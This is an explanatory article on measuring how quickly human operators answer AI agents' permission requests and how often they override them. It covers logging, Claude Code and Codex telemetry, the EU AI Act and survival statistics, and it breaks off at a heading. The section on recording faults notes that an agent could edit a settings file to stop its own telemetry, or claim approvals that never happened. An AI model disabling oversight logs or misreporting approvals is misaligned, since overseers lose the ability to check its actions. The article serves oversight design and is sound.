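# Measuring how fast people respond to AI systems and how often they override them, and why their own estimates are unreliable

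## What response latency and override rates are, and why they are measured

Many AI systems do part of their work only with a person's approval, or under the supervision of a person who can stop them. A coding agent (a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands by itself) may have to ask before it deletes a file. A bank's system may draft a loan decision for a clerk to confirm. The person who approves or supervises the work is the *operator*, and each time the system asks the operator for a decision, it makes a *request*. *Response latency* is the time between a request and the operator's decision. An *override* is a decision that replaces or blocks what the system proposed or did, and the *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of times the operator could have overridden the system.

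### The moments of a request

Suppose a coding agent is updating a web shop's software. It needs to run a command that changes the structure of the customer database, and its settings require it to ask first. The operator is at lunch. When she returns, she reads the command and clicks "approve".

| Moment | Clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | 12:25:00 | The agent puts its question and stops work |
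| Delivered | 12:25:02 | The question appears on the operator's screen |
| Seen | 13:05:00 | The operator sits down and starts to read |
| Decided | 13:05:40 | She clicks "approve" |
| Carried out | 13:05:43 | The command has run |

The response latency is 40 minutes and 40 seconds. The request waits 40 minutes before the operator starts to look at it (*queue time*), and she examines it for 40 seconds (*review time*). The computer then takes three more seconds, which are not part of the response latency.

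Delivery counts as a separate moment because it can fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to get a file location from a colleague. It sent the question to the wrong colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The agent was asking for information, not approval, but an approval request can be misdirected in the same way, and anyone who looked only at the waiting time would conclude that the person was slow. The moment when the person sees a request is even harder to determine, because software can record that a window opened but not that anyone read the request.

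Separating queue time from review time matters because operators who behave very differently can have the same total. Another operator might have been at her desk all along and spent the whole forty minutes checking what the command would do to existing orders. A team can cut queue time with better notifications or a second person on call, while review time depends mostly on how hard the request is and how clearly the system presents it. A manager who sees only the total and presses for a lower one may end up shortening the forty seconds of reading, even though the delay came from the operator being at lunch.

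### Three forms of oversight, and what counts as an override in each

In the lunch example, nothing happens to the database until the operator decides. This is *approval before an action*, and the operator can override the AI by rejecting the request or by editing it before it runs, say by pointing the command at a test copy of the database. Studies need a rule for which edits count as overrides, because some only correct a spelling mistake in a comment, while others change what the command does. A study that counts every edit will report a higher override rate than one that counts only changes of substance. If nobody answers and the request expires after an hour, the command does not run, but this is not an override because no operator made a decision.

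Under *monitoring with the power to interrupt*, the agent proceeds without asking and continues unless the operator interrupts it. Because there is no request to measure response time from, timing has to start at another event, such as the agent's first wrong step or the alarm that warns of it. Only some interruptions are overrides. Stopping the agent because it is about to delete the wrong folder is an override, but stopping it to add a forgotten detail or to go home is not. A count of all interruptions therefore includes some that aren't overrides.

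In *review afterwards*, the operator reads what the system did once the action has taken effect, and either lets it stand or overrides it by withdrawing the code or reopening the case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) grades agents' actions by how far anyone can undo them: a note in an internal case file is reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and an executed payment is irreversible. Because reviewers cannot reverse executed payments, a count of zero reversals would not show how well they had judged them.

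The denominator of an override rate depends on the form of oversight. For approvals, the natural denominator is the number of requests the operator decided. For later review, it is the number of actions that someone could still have undone. Monitoring has no obvious denominator, and dividing interruptions by steps, minutes or working sessions gives rates that can't be compared. Approvals have a similar problem, since Hsu and colleagues note that a system may ask for consent action by action, at checkpoints or for a whole batch. For example, forty seconds spent on a batch of thirty actions averages just over a second per action.

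One deployment often combines several forms. Hsu and colleagues propose sorting agents into tiers of autonomy. They describe a loan-application agent that pauses for approval before each entry it writes to the bank's systems, and a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts alone and passes the others to a person. The second agent produces requests, but each one goes to someone who has not been following the work. At a higher tier, a system approves or declines card payments within milliseconds under preset rules, and a person learns of the decision only afterwards.

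An operator can also shift a system from one form to another without changing its code. If she ticks "always allow" for a type of command, a rule will approve every later command of that type. These *automatic approvals* are not human decisions. Counting them as zero-second responses would make the operator seem faster than she is, and including them among the requests she decided would lower her override rate.

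### What the two quantities are for

The most obvious reason to measure response latency is to plan for how long an agent will stand idle. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and found that 68 percent of the deployed systems run at most ten steps before a human intervenes. Suppose a task takes sixty steps of twenty seconds each, or twenty minutes of work, and the agent must ask after every tenth step until the task is done, which makes five requests. If the operator answers each one in thirty seconds, the waits add two and a half minutes. If one of the five requests falls in the lunch break above, the task takes about an hour. The average latency is then some eight and a half minutes, which is not close to any of the five waits, so a planner needs the spread of response times as well as their mean.

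For this purpose the whole latency counts, queue time included. The answer bears on whether the agent should carry on with other parts of the task in the meantime, when a request should go to a second person, and what should happen if nobody replies. A long wait has a further cost, since the database or the code may have changed between the question and the approval. Fifteen of the twenty deployments that Pan and colleagues examined in interviews can operate asynchronously, which makes some waiting tolerable. (Their survey also has figures on latency, but those concern how long users will wait for the agent.)

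The number of requests matters as much as the time each one takes, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to that number. Wang and colleagues cite the READY benchmark, in which two systems differed by 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 percent and the other 29.6 percent.

Whether a person can act in time is a safety question, and latency helps answer it only when compared with the time available. An agent that takes an action every five seconds will complete twelve more while an operator spends a minute noticing a fault and reaching for the stop button. If those actions are drafts, someone has to tidy them up, but if they are payments, the operator has stopped the agent too late. For agents that call on a person when they get into difficulty, Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long the person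 takes to acknowledge the call, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does during the delay. The first two can differ greatly, because clicking "I'm here" takes a second and understanding a half-finished task takes much longer. They add that an agent with no human approver but a tested way of halting safely may be safer than one that relies on a person who cannot take over reliably.

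The third use is to check that approval is more than a formality. Hsu and colleagues use this check to judge how autonomous an agent really is. Their paper, a working draft of September 2026 for banks and their supervisors, was written largely from within MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. An institution that claims a person approves every material action would have to show the approval latency, the edit rate and the rejection rate. It would also need evidence that the screen displayed what the action would affect, and a sample of reviews checked for quality. If the claim is true, reviewers take time, sometimes edit and sometimes reject. Where the records show reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues would place the agent one tier of autonomy higher, regardless of its settings. They hold that an outside assessor's laboratory tests cannot replace this evidence, because only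 the approval log of the actual deployment can show whether people review actions or approve them by reflex.

The proposal makes a persuasive case for what to record but gives much less guidance on how to interpret it. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the operator has stopped reading or that the agent rarely proposes anything wrong. Two seconds is enough time to review a command that lists the files in a folder, but far too little for one that alters a customer database. Hsu and colleagues therefore add a test in which the institution slips in harmless but materially wrong proposals, blocks them before they take effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch. They acknowledge that the thresholds still need validation in the field, and say that more research is needed to learn which patterns in an approval log show careful review. Using these measures to judge reviewers also carries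 a risk, because reviewers who know their rejection rate is being watched can reject a few harmless proposals or wait before clicking. The draft calls for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", monitor their operation, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), "disregard, override or reverse" the output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no response time or override rate.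 It requires that people be able to override the system, but its wording allows for an operator who never does.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that others can trace how they functioned. It specifies minimum contents for the log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database consulted, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. They need not include how long the verification took. For other systems, whether the log must show the operator's decisions depends on which events count as relevant to risk and monitoring. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must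 keep the logs for at least six months, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the first large group of systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed that date. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The official text on EUR-Lex sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act) and 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product legislation (Annex I). Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

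### Asking instead of recording

Where an organisation has no usable log, a questionnaire is an inexpensive alternative. Much of what is known about how people oversee agents comes from self-reports. The ten-step figure from Pan and colleagues, for example, is based on what builders reported about their own systems, and the researchers describe direct auditing of deployed systems as a complementary approach that they are now pursuing. Interviews work well for some questions, such as why a team chose to limit its agent's autonomy, but it is less clear whether they work for questions about operators' own conduct. Wang and colleagues mention a controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, after running generic checks that were not suited to exposing them. That study measured people's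 confidence in their checking, so it leaves open whether operators can accurately report how fast they respond and how often they override the system. They might estimate both quite well.

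## How to record requests and decisions

Checking how well operators estimate their response times and overrides requires an accurate record of both. A minimal record for the database command that waited through lunch has eleven fields.

| Field | Lunch example | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | 0417 | An analyst cannot match a question to its answer |
| Proposed action, as displayed | Text of the command | Nobody can judge whether forty seconds was long enough |
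| Software version and permission settings | Ask before database changes | A change of settings looks like a change in the operator |
| Issued | 12:25:00 | Response latency has no starting point |
| Delivered | 12:25:02 | A late notice looks like a slow operator |
| Opened | 13:05:00 | Queue time and review time merge |
| Decided | 13:05:40 | The command's running time counts as the operator's |
| Decision and its scope | Approved, this command only | A standing permission looks like a single approval |
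| Who or what decided | The operator, by mouse click | Automatic approvals look human |
| Changes before running | None | An edited command counts as accepted unchanged |
| Later reversal | None so far | Overrides made in later review disappear |

The software should create the record when it issues the request and add the other values as they occur. If it waits for a decision, the log will omit requests that nobody answered. The decision field also needs more values than "approved" and "rejected". An operator can dismiss a question without answering it, a request can expire, and an agent can withdraw one because it found another way to do the task. If the log records all of these as "not approved", an analyst will overstate the override rate.

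The log should keep the proposed action as the operator saw it, because a long command may not fit on the screen. For this reason, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no longer lets an operator approve a call from its list of recently blocked calls if she can't read the call in full, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window (Anthropic, 2026, release notes for 30 October).

### What Claude Code and Codex record

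Claude Code can export its records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending data about a running program to a monitoring system. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference page for this feature, describes three kinds of data. Metrics are running totals, events are single dated entries, and traces are made up of *spans*, which are timed records of single steps. Export is off by default. Traces need a separate setting because they are still in beta, and Anthropic warns that span names and attributes may change between releases.

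Each time the agent uses a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file, the trace gains a span called `claude_code.tool`. This span contains `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`, which covers the wait for permission, and `claude_code.tool.execution`, which covers the tool's run. The waiting span records a duration in milliseconds, a decision (`accept` or `reject`) and a `source`. For the lunch request, the wait would be 2,440,000 milliseconds and the execution 3,000. The outer span's duration includes both, so it is a poor measure of the operator's response time. If she approves a test run after two seconds and the tests take ten minutes, the outer span is about three hundred times as long as her response. The trace doesn't record when she opened the request, so it gives her response latency but not how much of it was queue time and how much was review time.

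The `source` shows who or what decided. It also appears in a separate event, `claude_code.tool_decision`, which shares an identifier (`tool_use_id`) with the tool span. The values of `source` mean different things in an interactive session, where someone works at the terminal, and in a session run by a program. A program can run a session through Anthropic's Agent SDK (a toolkit for building applications) or with the command-line option `-p`.

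| `source` | Interactive session | Session run by a program |
|---|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | Operator chose "Yes", or gave access to files for the rest of the session | Also later calls under the same grant |
| `user_permanent` | Operator chose "Yes, and don't ask again" | Also later calls that match the saved rule |
| `user_reject` | Operator chose "No" | Also calls that match a deny rule in personal settings |
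| `user_abort` | Operator dismissed the question | Also interruptions while a request was pending |
| `hook` | A script attached to the permission step decided | Same |
| `config` | A rule, setting or mode decided, or the question itself failed | Same |

An operator might click "don't ask again" for a test command, and the agent might then run the command forty-nine more times. The log of an interactive session will correctly contain one `user_permanent` decision and forty-nine `config` decisions. The log of a session run by a program will contain fifty `user_permanent` decisions, so an analyst who counts every value beginning with "user" will count fifty human approvals, although the operator clicked only once.

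The meanings of logged values also change between versions. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged a failed permission question as `user_reject`, and it now logs one as `config`. A team that updated halfway through a study could see its recorded rejections fall even though its operators behaved the same way.

Software makes some of these decisions by judgement as well as by fixed rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans run in auto mode from 14 August 2026, unless the user has pinned another default. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) checks the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, another of its agents, lists a `classifier_verdict` attribute, which can be "unavailable" if the check could not run or finish. Cowork then denies the call, and the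 event's source is `config`. An analyst who ignored the source would mistake a classifier outage for many rejections by operators. Analysts could make the same mistake with a setting that Anthropic added on 6 November, which makes Claude Code deny any call that would otherwise wait for a person.

Claude Code emits `tool_result` only for tools that ran, so an override rate calculated from that event alone is always zero, even if operators rejected many calls. One user reported that version 2.1.42 emitted `tool_result` but not `tool_decision` in sessions started with `-p`. A team should therefore make a few test approvals and rejections in each mode and check that they appear in the log.

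Two of the table's remaining fields take extra work to fill in. The setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds the tool's parameters to both the `tool_decision` and `tool_result` events. If the command differs between them, something rewrote it at the permission step. No documented event records a later reversal, but the same setting adds the identifier of each successful commit (a saved set of code changes), so an analyst can search the project's history for a later commit that undid it.

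OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also uses OpenTelemetry. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a `codex.tool_decision` event whose source is either the configuration or the user, a shorter list than Claude Code's. Codex has a separate value, `approved_for_session`, for approvals that last until the session ends, whereas Claude Code uses `user_temporary` both for a single "Yes" and for session-wide access to files. Codex events record how long a tool ran but not how long the permission decision took, so an analyst has to estimate the wait from the times of other events. Vaughan also notes that Codex records the approval policy only once, when the conversation starts. Claude Code records an event for each change of permission mode, which makes it easier to find when an operator stopped being asked for permission.

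### Recording faults

A complete record can still contain wrong values. If the clock starts when the agent issues its request, the operator's measured response time includes any delay in delivery. The receiving device should therefore confirm when it displayed the request.

An unattended screen causes the opposite error. If the question appears on the operator's monitor at 12:25:02 and stays there for forty minutes while she eats, a log that counts review from when the window opens will include all forty minutes. Hiding the command until she clicks to reveal it can help, but this adds a click to every request, and she can still walk away afterwards. Claude Code's active-time metric excludes idle periods, but it is a running total and can't be broken down by request.

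Some apparently human approvals come from programs. Matins (2026), a news brief, repeats a June release note saying that Claude Code had treated scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other software) as keyboard input. After the fix, they "can no longer approve a pending action", which implies that a timer could previously have answered a question meant for a person. Applications built on the Agent SDK can answer permission questions through a function that the developer writes. That function might show the question to someone or return "yes" immediately, so it should record which it did. Such applications also need to record the name of the person who answered because, according to Anthropic, the identity in the log is that of the account the service uses, not the end user.

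A log can also record an accurate response time for a decision the operator did not make. Suppose she is typing a message when a permission question appears, and the Enter key she meant for the message approves the command. The log will show a human approval within a few hundredths of a second. An interface can prevent this by discarding keys pressed before the question was visible and ignoring input for the first half-second. It also has to interpret later keys correctly. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates* (2026) describes a bug in the comment field of a permission question. Pressing Shift+Tab was supposed to close the field, but it approved the edit and granted permission to edit files for the whole session.

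When one click approves a batch, the log has to show that the decisions belong together. If an operator spends forty seconds reviewing thirty actions and the software copies that time into all thirty records, the total comes to twenty minutes of review instead of forty seconds. A shared batch identifier lets the analyst count the time once.

Clocks on different machines can disagree by a few seconds, which hardly matters for a forty-minute wait but can ruin the measurement of a short one. If a server issues a request and the operator approves it two seconds later on a phone whose clock is three seconds behind, her approval appears to come one second before the request. Deleting negative response times leaves the same error in the positive ones. It is safer to measure each interval on one machine, with a counter that doesn't change when someone resets the clock, and to use recorded dates and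 times only to put events in order.

Records can also go missing without warning. Anthropic says that, by default, an agent keeps running normally when its telemetry cannot reach the collector (the program that receives it), and the application gets no error message. If the process is killed, any data still waiting to be sent is lost. The bug report *tool_call:completed event lost after connection reconnect in stream-json mode*, from the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, describes a tool call whose completion never appeared in the output. The program reading the output therefore treated the call as pending forever, and a step that should have contained about two tool calls ended up with eleven. If an approval event were lost this way, the request would look as if the operator never answered it.

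The last fault is that the agent may control the log. An agent's own summary that "the user approved the migration" is not evidence that she did. Claude Code's telemetry is better evidence because ordinary program code produces it, not the language model. But the same program runs the agent and reports on it, often on a machine where the agent can change files. Anthropic notes that a settings file in a project's repository can switch off one kind of export, such as events, unless the organisation's central settings (or certain others) fix the value. An agent that managed to edit that file could therefore stop the log of later sessions. Claude Code prompts the operator before its file tools change settings files, but this helps only if the operator reads the prompt. The organisation should fix the export settings centrally and send the records to a system that the agent cannot write to. For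 high-stakes actions, a separate service should request the approval and record the answer.

### What a gap in elapsed time can show

Without approval events, an analyst may have nothing to work with except unexplained time. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project with a public pool of 665,453 steps taken by Claude and Codex agents, has measured such time in Codex sessions. For each tool call it takes the *end-to-end time*, from the moment the model issues the call until the log receives the output, and the *internal time*, which is how long the command itself ran according to Codex. The gap is

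gap = max(end-to-end time − internal time, 0)

Over about 338,000 calls, the gaps add up to 129.7 hours, or 21.7 percent of the end-to-end time. The gap includes any wait for an operator's approval, but also scheduling delays and the time the shell (the program that runs commands) takes to start. Because the traces contain no approval events, TraceLab treats the gap as an upper limit on waiting around the call, not as a measurement of approvals.

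Half of the gaps are no longer than 0.16 seconds and 90 percent are no longer than 0.31 seconds, which is too short for an operator to read a command and decide about it. So at most a tenth of the calls, or about 34,000, can have waited for an operator who read the request first. The other calls add up to at most about 26 of the 129.7 hours, so these 34,000 account for at least four-fifths of the total, with an average gap of around eleven seconds or more. We can't tell from the trace whether a person was reading during those gaps or the computer was slow. The short gaps aren't evidence of careless approval, since a rule may have let those calls through without asking anyone.

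Differences between tools help a little. Calls that launch a shell command account for 108.7 hours of the total gap between end-to-end and internal time. TraceLab describes this as consistent with waits for permission, but these calls also have to start a shell. Calls that send input to a program already running took 429.3 hours end to end, with a gap of only 18.7 hours, so treating their end-to-end time as human waiting would overstate the wait by more than 400 hours. An override rate can't be calculated from these data, because TraceLab includes only calls with both times, and a rejected command never runs, so it should have no internal time.

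### Finer instruments and their cost in privacy

To separate queue time from review time, software needs some sign that the operator is looking at the request. One possible sign is a *focus event*, the signal a computer generates when a window becomes active. Focus events are easy to record, but an operator with two monitors can read a window that isn't active, and any operator can leave a window active while talking to a colleague.

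Scrolling is more informative for long requests. If an operator approves 400 lines of changed code without scrolling, on a screen that shows 50, she can't have seen most of the change there, however long she took. But scrolling to the bottom doesn't prove that she read anything. An eye tracker can show whether she looked at the line that names the live database, but not whether she understood what the command would do to it.

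Each of these instruments also records information unrelated to the request. Focus events show when people take breaks and which programs they use, and eye tracking usually needs a camera pointed at the face. For most workplaces, a better estimate of review time does not seem to justify this intrusion on privacy. A short study with volunteers could measure how far off the ordinary log is, and the organisation could then return to using it.

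Even that log contains personal data. Anthropic says that Cowork events on its own service always include the user's email address, and that they include the paths of connected folders even when an administrator has switched off all content. The text of commands is more sensitive, since it can include a password or a customer's name, but an analyst needs it to judge whether a two-second approval was too quick. One compromise is an attribute that Anthropic lists for Claude Code's traces, which gives only the category of a command, such as version control or package management. An organisation can also replace names with codes, store the key separately, and give line managers team totals instead of individual times.

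A team must also keep the records long enough to use them. Claude Code deletes its local session transcripts after thirty days by default, so a team that keeps the default can't use them to reconstruct approvals half a year later. If the system counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the six-month minimum for keeping logs also applies.

### Whether people act differently when timed

Recording response times may change the behaviour being measured. For approvals of AI agents' requests, the reasons to expect this are theoretical, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Operators who think their manager wants speed have a reason to read less, while those who think quick approvals look negligent may just wait before clicking. Either group could also avoid being timed by ticking "always allow", and the remaining timed requests would no longer be typical of the work.

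Some of this should be visible in the log. If an organisation announces that approvals under ten seconds will trigger an audit, and a cluster of approvals then appears at eleven or twelve seconds, operators are probably waiting for the ten seconds to pass before they approve. A rise in `user_permanent` decisions or permission mode changes after the announcement would suggest that they are avoiding the questions.

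An organisation could test directly whether being watched changes how fast operators respond. Many teams export telemetry to track costs and faults before anyone thinks of using it to study operators, so the organisation may already have response times from before anyone was studying them. It could tell some teams about the new use of the data a month before the others, and compare the two groups during that month. Comparing them helps avoid mistaking the effect of a new model or a busy season for an effect of being watched. The operators did not know that anyone would study their earlier response times, so the organisation should ask them or their representatives before it uses those records. Some will probably refuse, and if the people who refuse are also the ones who approve fastest, the comparison will understate how much the timing changed.

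## How to calculate latency and override rates from a log

Even from a log with no recording faults, an analyst can calculate several different estimates of how fast an operator responds. Suppose the analyst follows ten requests for half an hour each. The operator answers eight of them, after 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15, 40 and 600 seconds. The other two are still open at 1,800 seconds.

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
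|---|---|---|
| Median of the eight answered requests | 9 seconds | How long did a typical answer take, among requests that got one? |
| Mean of the eight answered requests | 86 seconds | How much waiting was there per answered request? |
| Median of all ten | 12.5 seconds | How long did it take until half of the requests had an answer? |
| Mean wait of all ten, up to the half-hour limit | About 429 seconds | How long did the agent stand idle per request in the first half-hour? |

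The mean is 86 seconds largely because one slow answer took 600 of the 688 total seconds. Without it, the mean would be under 13 seconds. The median of all ten requests is much more stable. It stays at 12.5 seconds whether the operator answers the two open requests after an hour or never, because the analyst only needs to know that both will take longer than 15 seconds.

The mean of 429 seconds depends on the half-hour limit. If the analyst followed each request for an hour and the same two stayed open, the mean would be 789 seconds. Anyone planning for idle time needs this kind of mean, with the limit stated next to it. The 429-second figure is exact if the agent gives up after half an hour, and otherwise it is a minimum.

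Leaving out open requests makes operators look faster than they are, and the error grows with the share left out. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which someone then merges or closes. When the data was collected, 6.9 percent were still open, and the decision times cover only the rest. GitHub's Copilot agent had a notably larger share still open than the other agents, so its median decision time of 13 hours probably understates the real wait by more than the other agents' medians do.

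### Requests that are still open

An open request is a *censored observation*, meaning the log gives only a minimum for its wait. If the analyst has followed every request for the same length of time, they can find the median by counting. But in most logs, requests start at different times, and some are only seconds old when the log ends.

Suppose one of the two open requests was only 30 seconds old at that point, and the analyst wants to know what share of requests the operator answers within a minute. If she drops the young request, the share is seven out of nine, or 78 percent. If she counts it as unanswered, the share is seven out of ten, or 70 percent. The first method discards the fact that the request went 30 seconds without an answer, and the second assumes the operator would not have answered it in the 30 seconds that remained.

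The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses exactly as much of each request as the log contains. The analyst puts the answer times in order. At each one she counts the requests that were open and under observation just before it (*n*) and the answers that came at that moment (*d*). The share still waiting after time *t* is the product

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … , over all answer times up to t

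| Answer time (seconds) | Open and observed just before | Answers | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 600 | 2 | 1 | 13% |

The recent request counts as open up to 15 seconds but drops out of the count by 40 seconds, when three requests remain open instead of four. One of those three gets its answer, so two-thirds of the 40 percent that were still waiting remain unanswered, or about 27 percent. The estimated share answered within one minute is therefore 73 percent. The median is still between 10 and 15 seconds.

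Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the method for cancer studies, where the event is a death or a relapse. They warn that the end of the curve is often too uncertain to interpret, because few patients are left by then. In the example above, the step at 600 seconds is based on only two requests.

The method also assumes that observation ends for reasons unrelated to the wait. According to Clark and colleagues, people who drop out of observation must be as likely to have the event later as those who remain. A log that an analyst exports every Monday at noon roughly meets this condition. A log that ends when the operator closes her laptop may not, because she might close it when she faces a request she doesn't want to deal with that evening. The slowest requests would then drop out of the calculation early, and the estimated response times would be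 too short. An analyst can check how much this matters by calculating the two extremes. The share would be 80 percent if the operator had answered the young request before the minute was up, and 70 percent if she hadn't. When so few requests are missing that the extremes are close, the assumption hardly matters.

Groups being compared also need to be observed for the same length of time. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared how long pull requests by agents and by people took to be merged or closed in the same repositories (where each project's code is stored). The agents' records stopped on 30 July 2025, but the human ones ran until June 2026, so people's pull requests had up to eleven more months to reach an outcome. When Russo applied the July date to both, 8.1 percent of the resolved human pull requests counted as open again. This also changed the size of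 the main result, which was that speed varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for human ones. The ratio of the two variances rose from 1.39 to 1.76.

Russo did not fit a survival model and notes that the comparison leaves out the longest waits. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) used survival analysis on pull requests in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* After projects adopted an AI reviewer, human contributions were reviewed faster, but those from bot accounts took longer to review and merge.

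### Requests that the agent withdraws

An agent may withdraw a request because it found a way to do without the command. The operator can then no longer answer the request, so a withdrawal is a *competing outcome*. Treating it as if the log had ended while the request was still open gives a wrong result.

Suppose that in the original example the agent withdraws the two unanswered requests after 20 seconds. If the analyst treats them as censored, two requests remain at 40 seconds. The answer at 40 seconds cuts the share still waiting from 40 to 20 percent, and the one at 600 seconds cuts it to zero. The curve then implies that the operator eventually answers every request, although she answered only eight of ten. This happens because treating the withdrawn requests as censored assumes that she would have answered them at the same pace as the others.

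Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, set out a calculation in two steps for patients who may die of something else before the disease under study appears. Applied to requests, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the share of requests still open at each moment, with answers and withdrawals both ending the wait.
2. At each answer time, multiply the share open just before it by the fraction of those requests that got an answer then, and add up the results.

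In the example, the first six answers contribute ten percentage points each. After the withdrawals, 20 percent of the requests are still open. The answer at 40 seconds accounts for half of these, and the answer at 600 seconds accounts for the rest. The totals are 80 percent answered and 20 percent withdrawn, which matches the log.

The curve that treats withdrawals as censored estimates how fast the operator would respond if the agent never withdrew a request. That estimate is accurate only if withdrawals are unrelated to how long she would have taken. This seems unlikely, since the longer a request waits, the more time the agent has to find another way to proceed. The two-step method can also separate approvals from rejections, which shows whether an operator takes longer to reject a request than to approve one.

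### Long tails, nights and weekends

Response times usually have a long tail, with many quick answers and a few very slow ones. For pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, Nachuma and Zibran found a median time to decision of under one hour and a mean of about 19.4 hours. Neither figure shows how widely the waits vary, so latency reports should also include percentiles, such as the 90th, which is the time within which 90 percent of requests are answered.

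The choice of percentiles also matters. *Percentiles vs averages*, a page by the database company ClickHouse, gives an example of 1,000 requests to a computer service, of which 988 take 52 milliseconds and 12 take 2,400. The median and the 95th percentile are both 52 milliseconds, but the 99th is 2,400. If one approval in a hundred is urgent, a team that reports only the 95th percentile could miss every delay that matters. A small log has too few requests to estimate high percentiles precisely. In the ten-request example, the 80th percentile is 600 seconds, and the 90th is known only to be above 1,800.

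Averaging the percentiles of separate groups is a common mistake, as phredmoyer points out in conference slides on measuring latency. Suppose the day shift answers 195 requests in 30 seconds each and the night shift answers five in eight hours each. The average of the two 95th percentiles is about four hours, but the 95th percentile of all 200 requests is 30 seconds. The share answered within a fixed time, such as one minute, is easier to combine because the analyst can add up each group's counts.

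Nights and weekends account for many of the longest latencies. If an agent issues a request at 17:55 on Friday and the operator approves it at 9:05 on Monday, the response latency is 63 hours and 10 minutes, but only ten minutes of that fall within a nine-to-six working day. The full latency is the right figure for planning the agent's work, though working time is a fairer measure of how quickly the operator responded. Deleting weekend requests as outliers would hide a real delay, so latency is better reported separately by the hour and day of the request.

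Even the median can mislead when a distribution has two peaks. Russo found that 57.7 percent of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The overall median is therefore under six minutes, much shorter than the typical wait for a reviewed change. Plotting the waits on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the time by ten, makes both peaks visible. Some of the quick merges may have been made by bots, since the records don't show which closing events were automatic.

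### Choosing the denominator of an override rate

A second invented log covers 1,000 actions by a coding agent. A rule approves 800 of them, and the other 200 prompt the operator for a decision. She rejects 6 and approves 194, and she later edits or undoes 14 of the actions she approved.

| Overrides counted | Divided by | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rejections | 1,000 actions | 0.6% | How often did she stop an action before it ran? |
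| 6 rejections | 200 requests | 3% | How often did she refuse when asked? |
| 6 rejections and 14 later changes | 200 requests | 10% | How often did a proposal she saw fail to stand? |

All three rates are correct. A company could quote 0.6 percent to show how reliable its agent is, or 10 percent to show how closely its staff supervise it. A reader who sees only "override rate" can't tell which of the three it is. None of them measures whether the operator was right to override. Measuring that requires a test with planted errors.

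The overrides in the numerator must come from the actions in the denominator. If the operator also undid five of the 800 actions that the rule approved, dividing all 25 overrides by 200 requests would give 12.5 percent, a rate with no clear meaning. The analyst could divide the 25 by all 1,000 actions, which gives 2.5 percent, or leave out the five and divide the remaining 20 by the 200 requests, which gives 10 percent.

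Censoring also affects counts of changes the operator makes after approval. She has had a month to undo an action she approved last month but only a day to undo one she approved yesterday, so recent weeks will seem to have fewer overrides. One solution is to count only changes she makes within, say, 30 days of approval, and to leave out approvals less than 30 days old.

The override rate also depends on how much each action does. If a new version of the agent splits each long command into three short ones, the number of requests may triple. If it does, an operator who objects to the same proposals as before, and rejects one short command each time, will have a third of her former override rate.

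When a person monitors a system and can take over at any time, the denominator of the override rate is usually a length of time. *AURA* (2026), a study of remotely supervised navigation through cities, measured both takeovers per unit of time and the share of time under human control in 29 simulated scenarios. When it made each takeover last longer, the person took over less often but was in control for more of the time, because events that would have triggered a new takeover happened during one already under way. A person who is steering can't take over again, so time spent steering should be left out of the denominator. If someone takes over twelve times in an hour and steers for twenty minutes in total, the rate is twelve per hour overall and eighteen per hour of automatic driving.

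### What standing permissions leave behind

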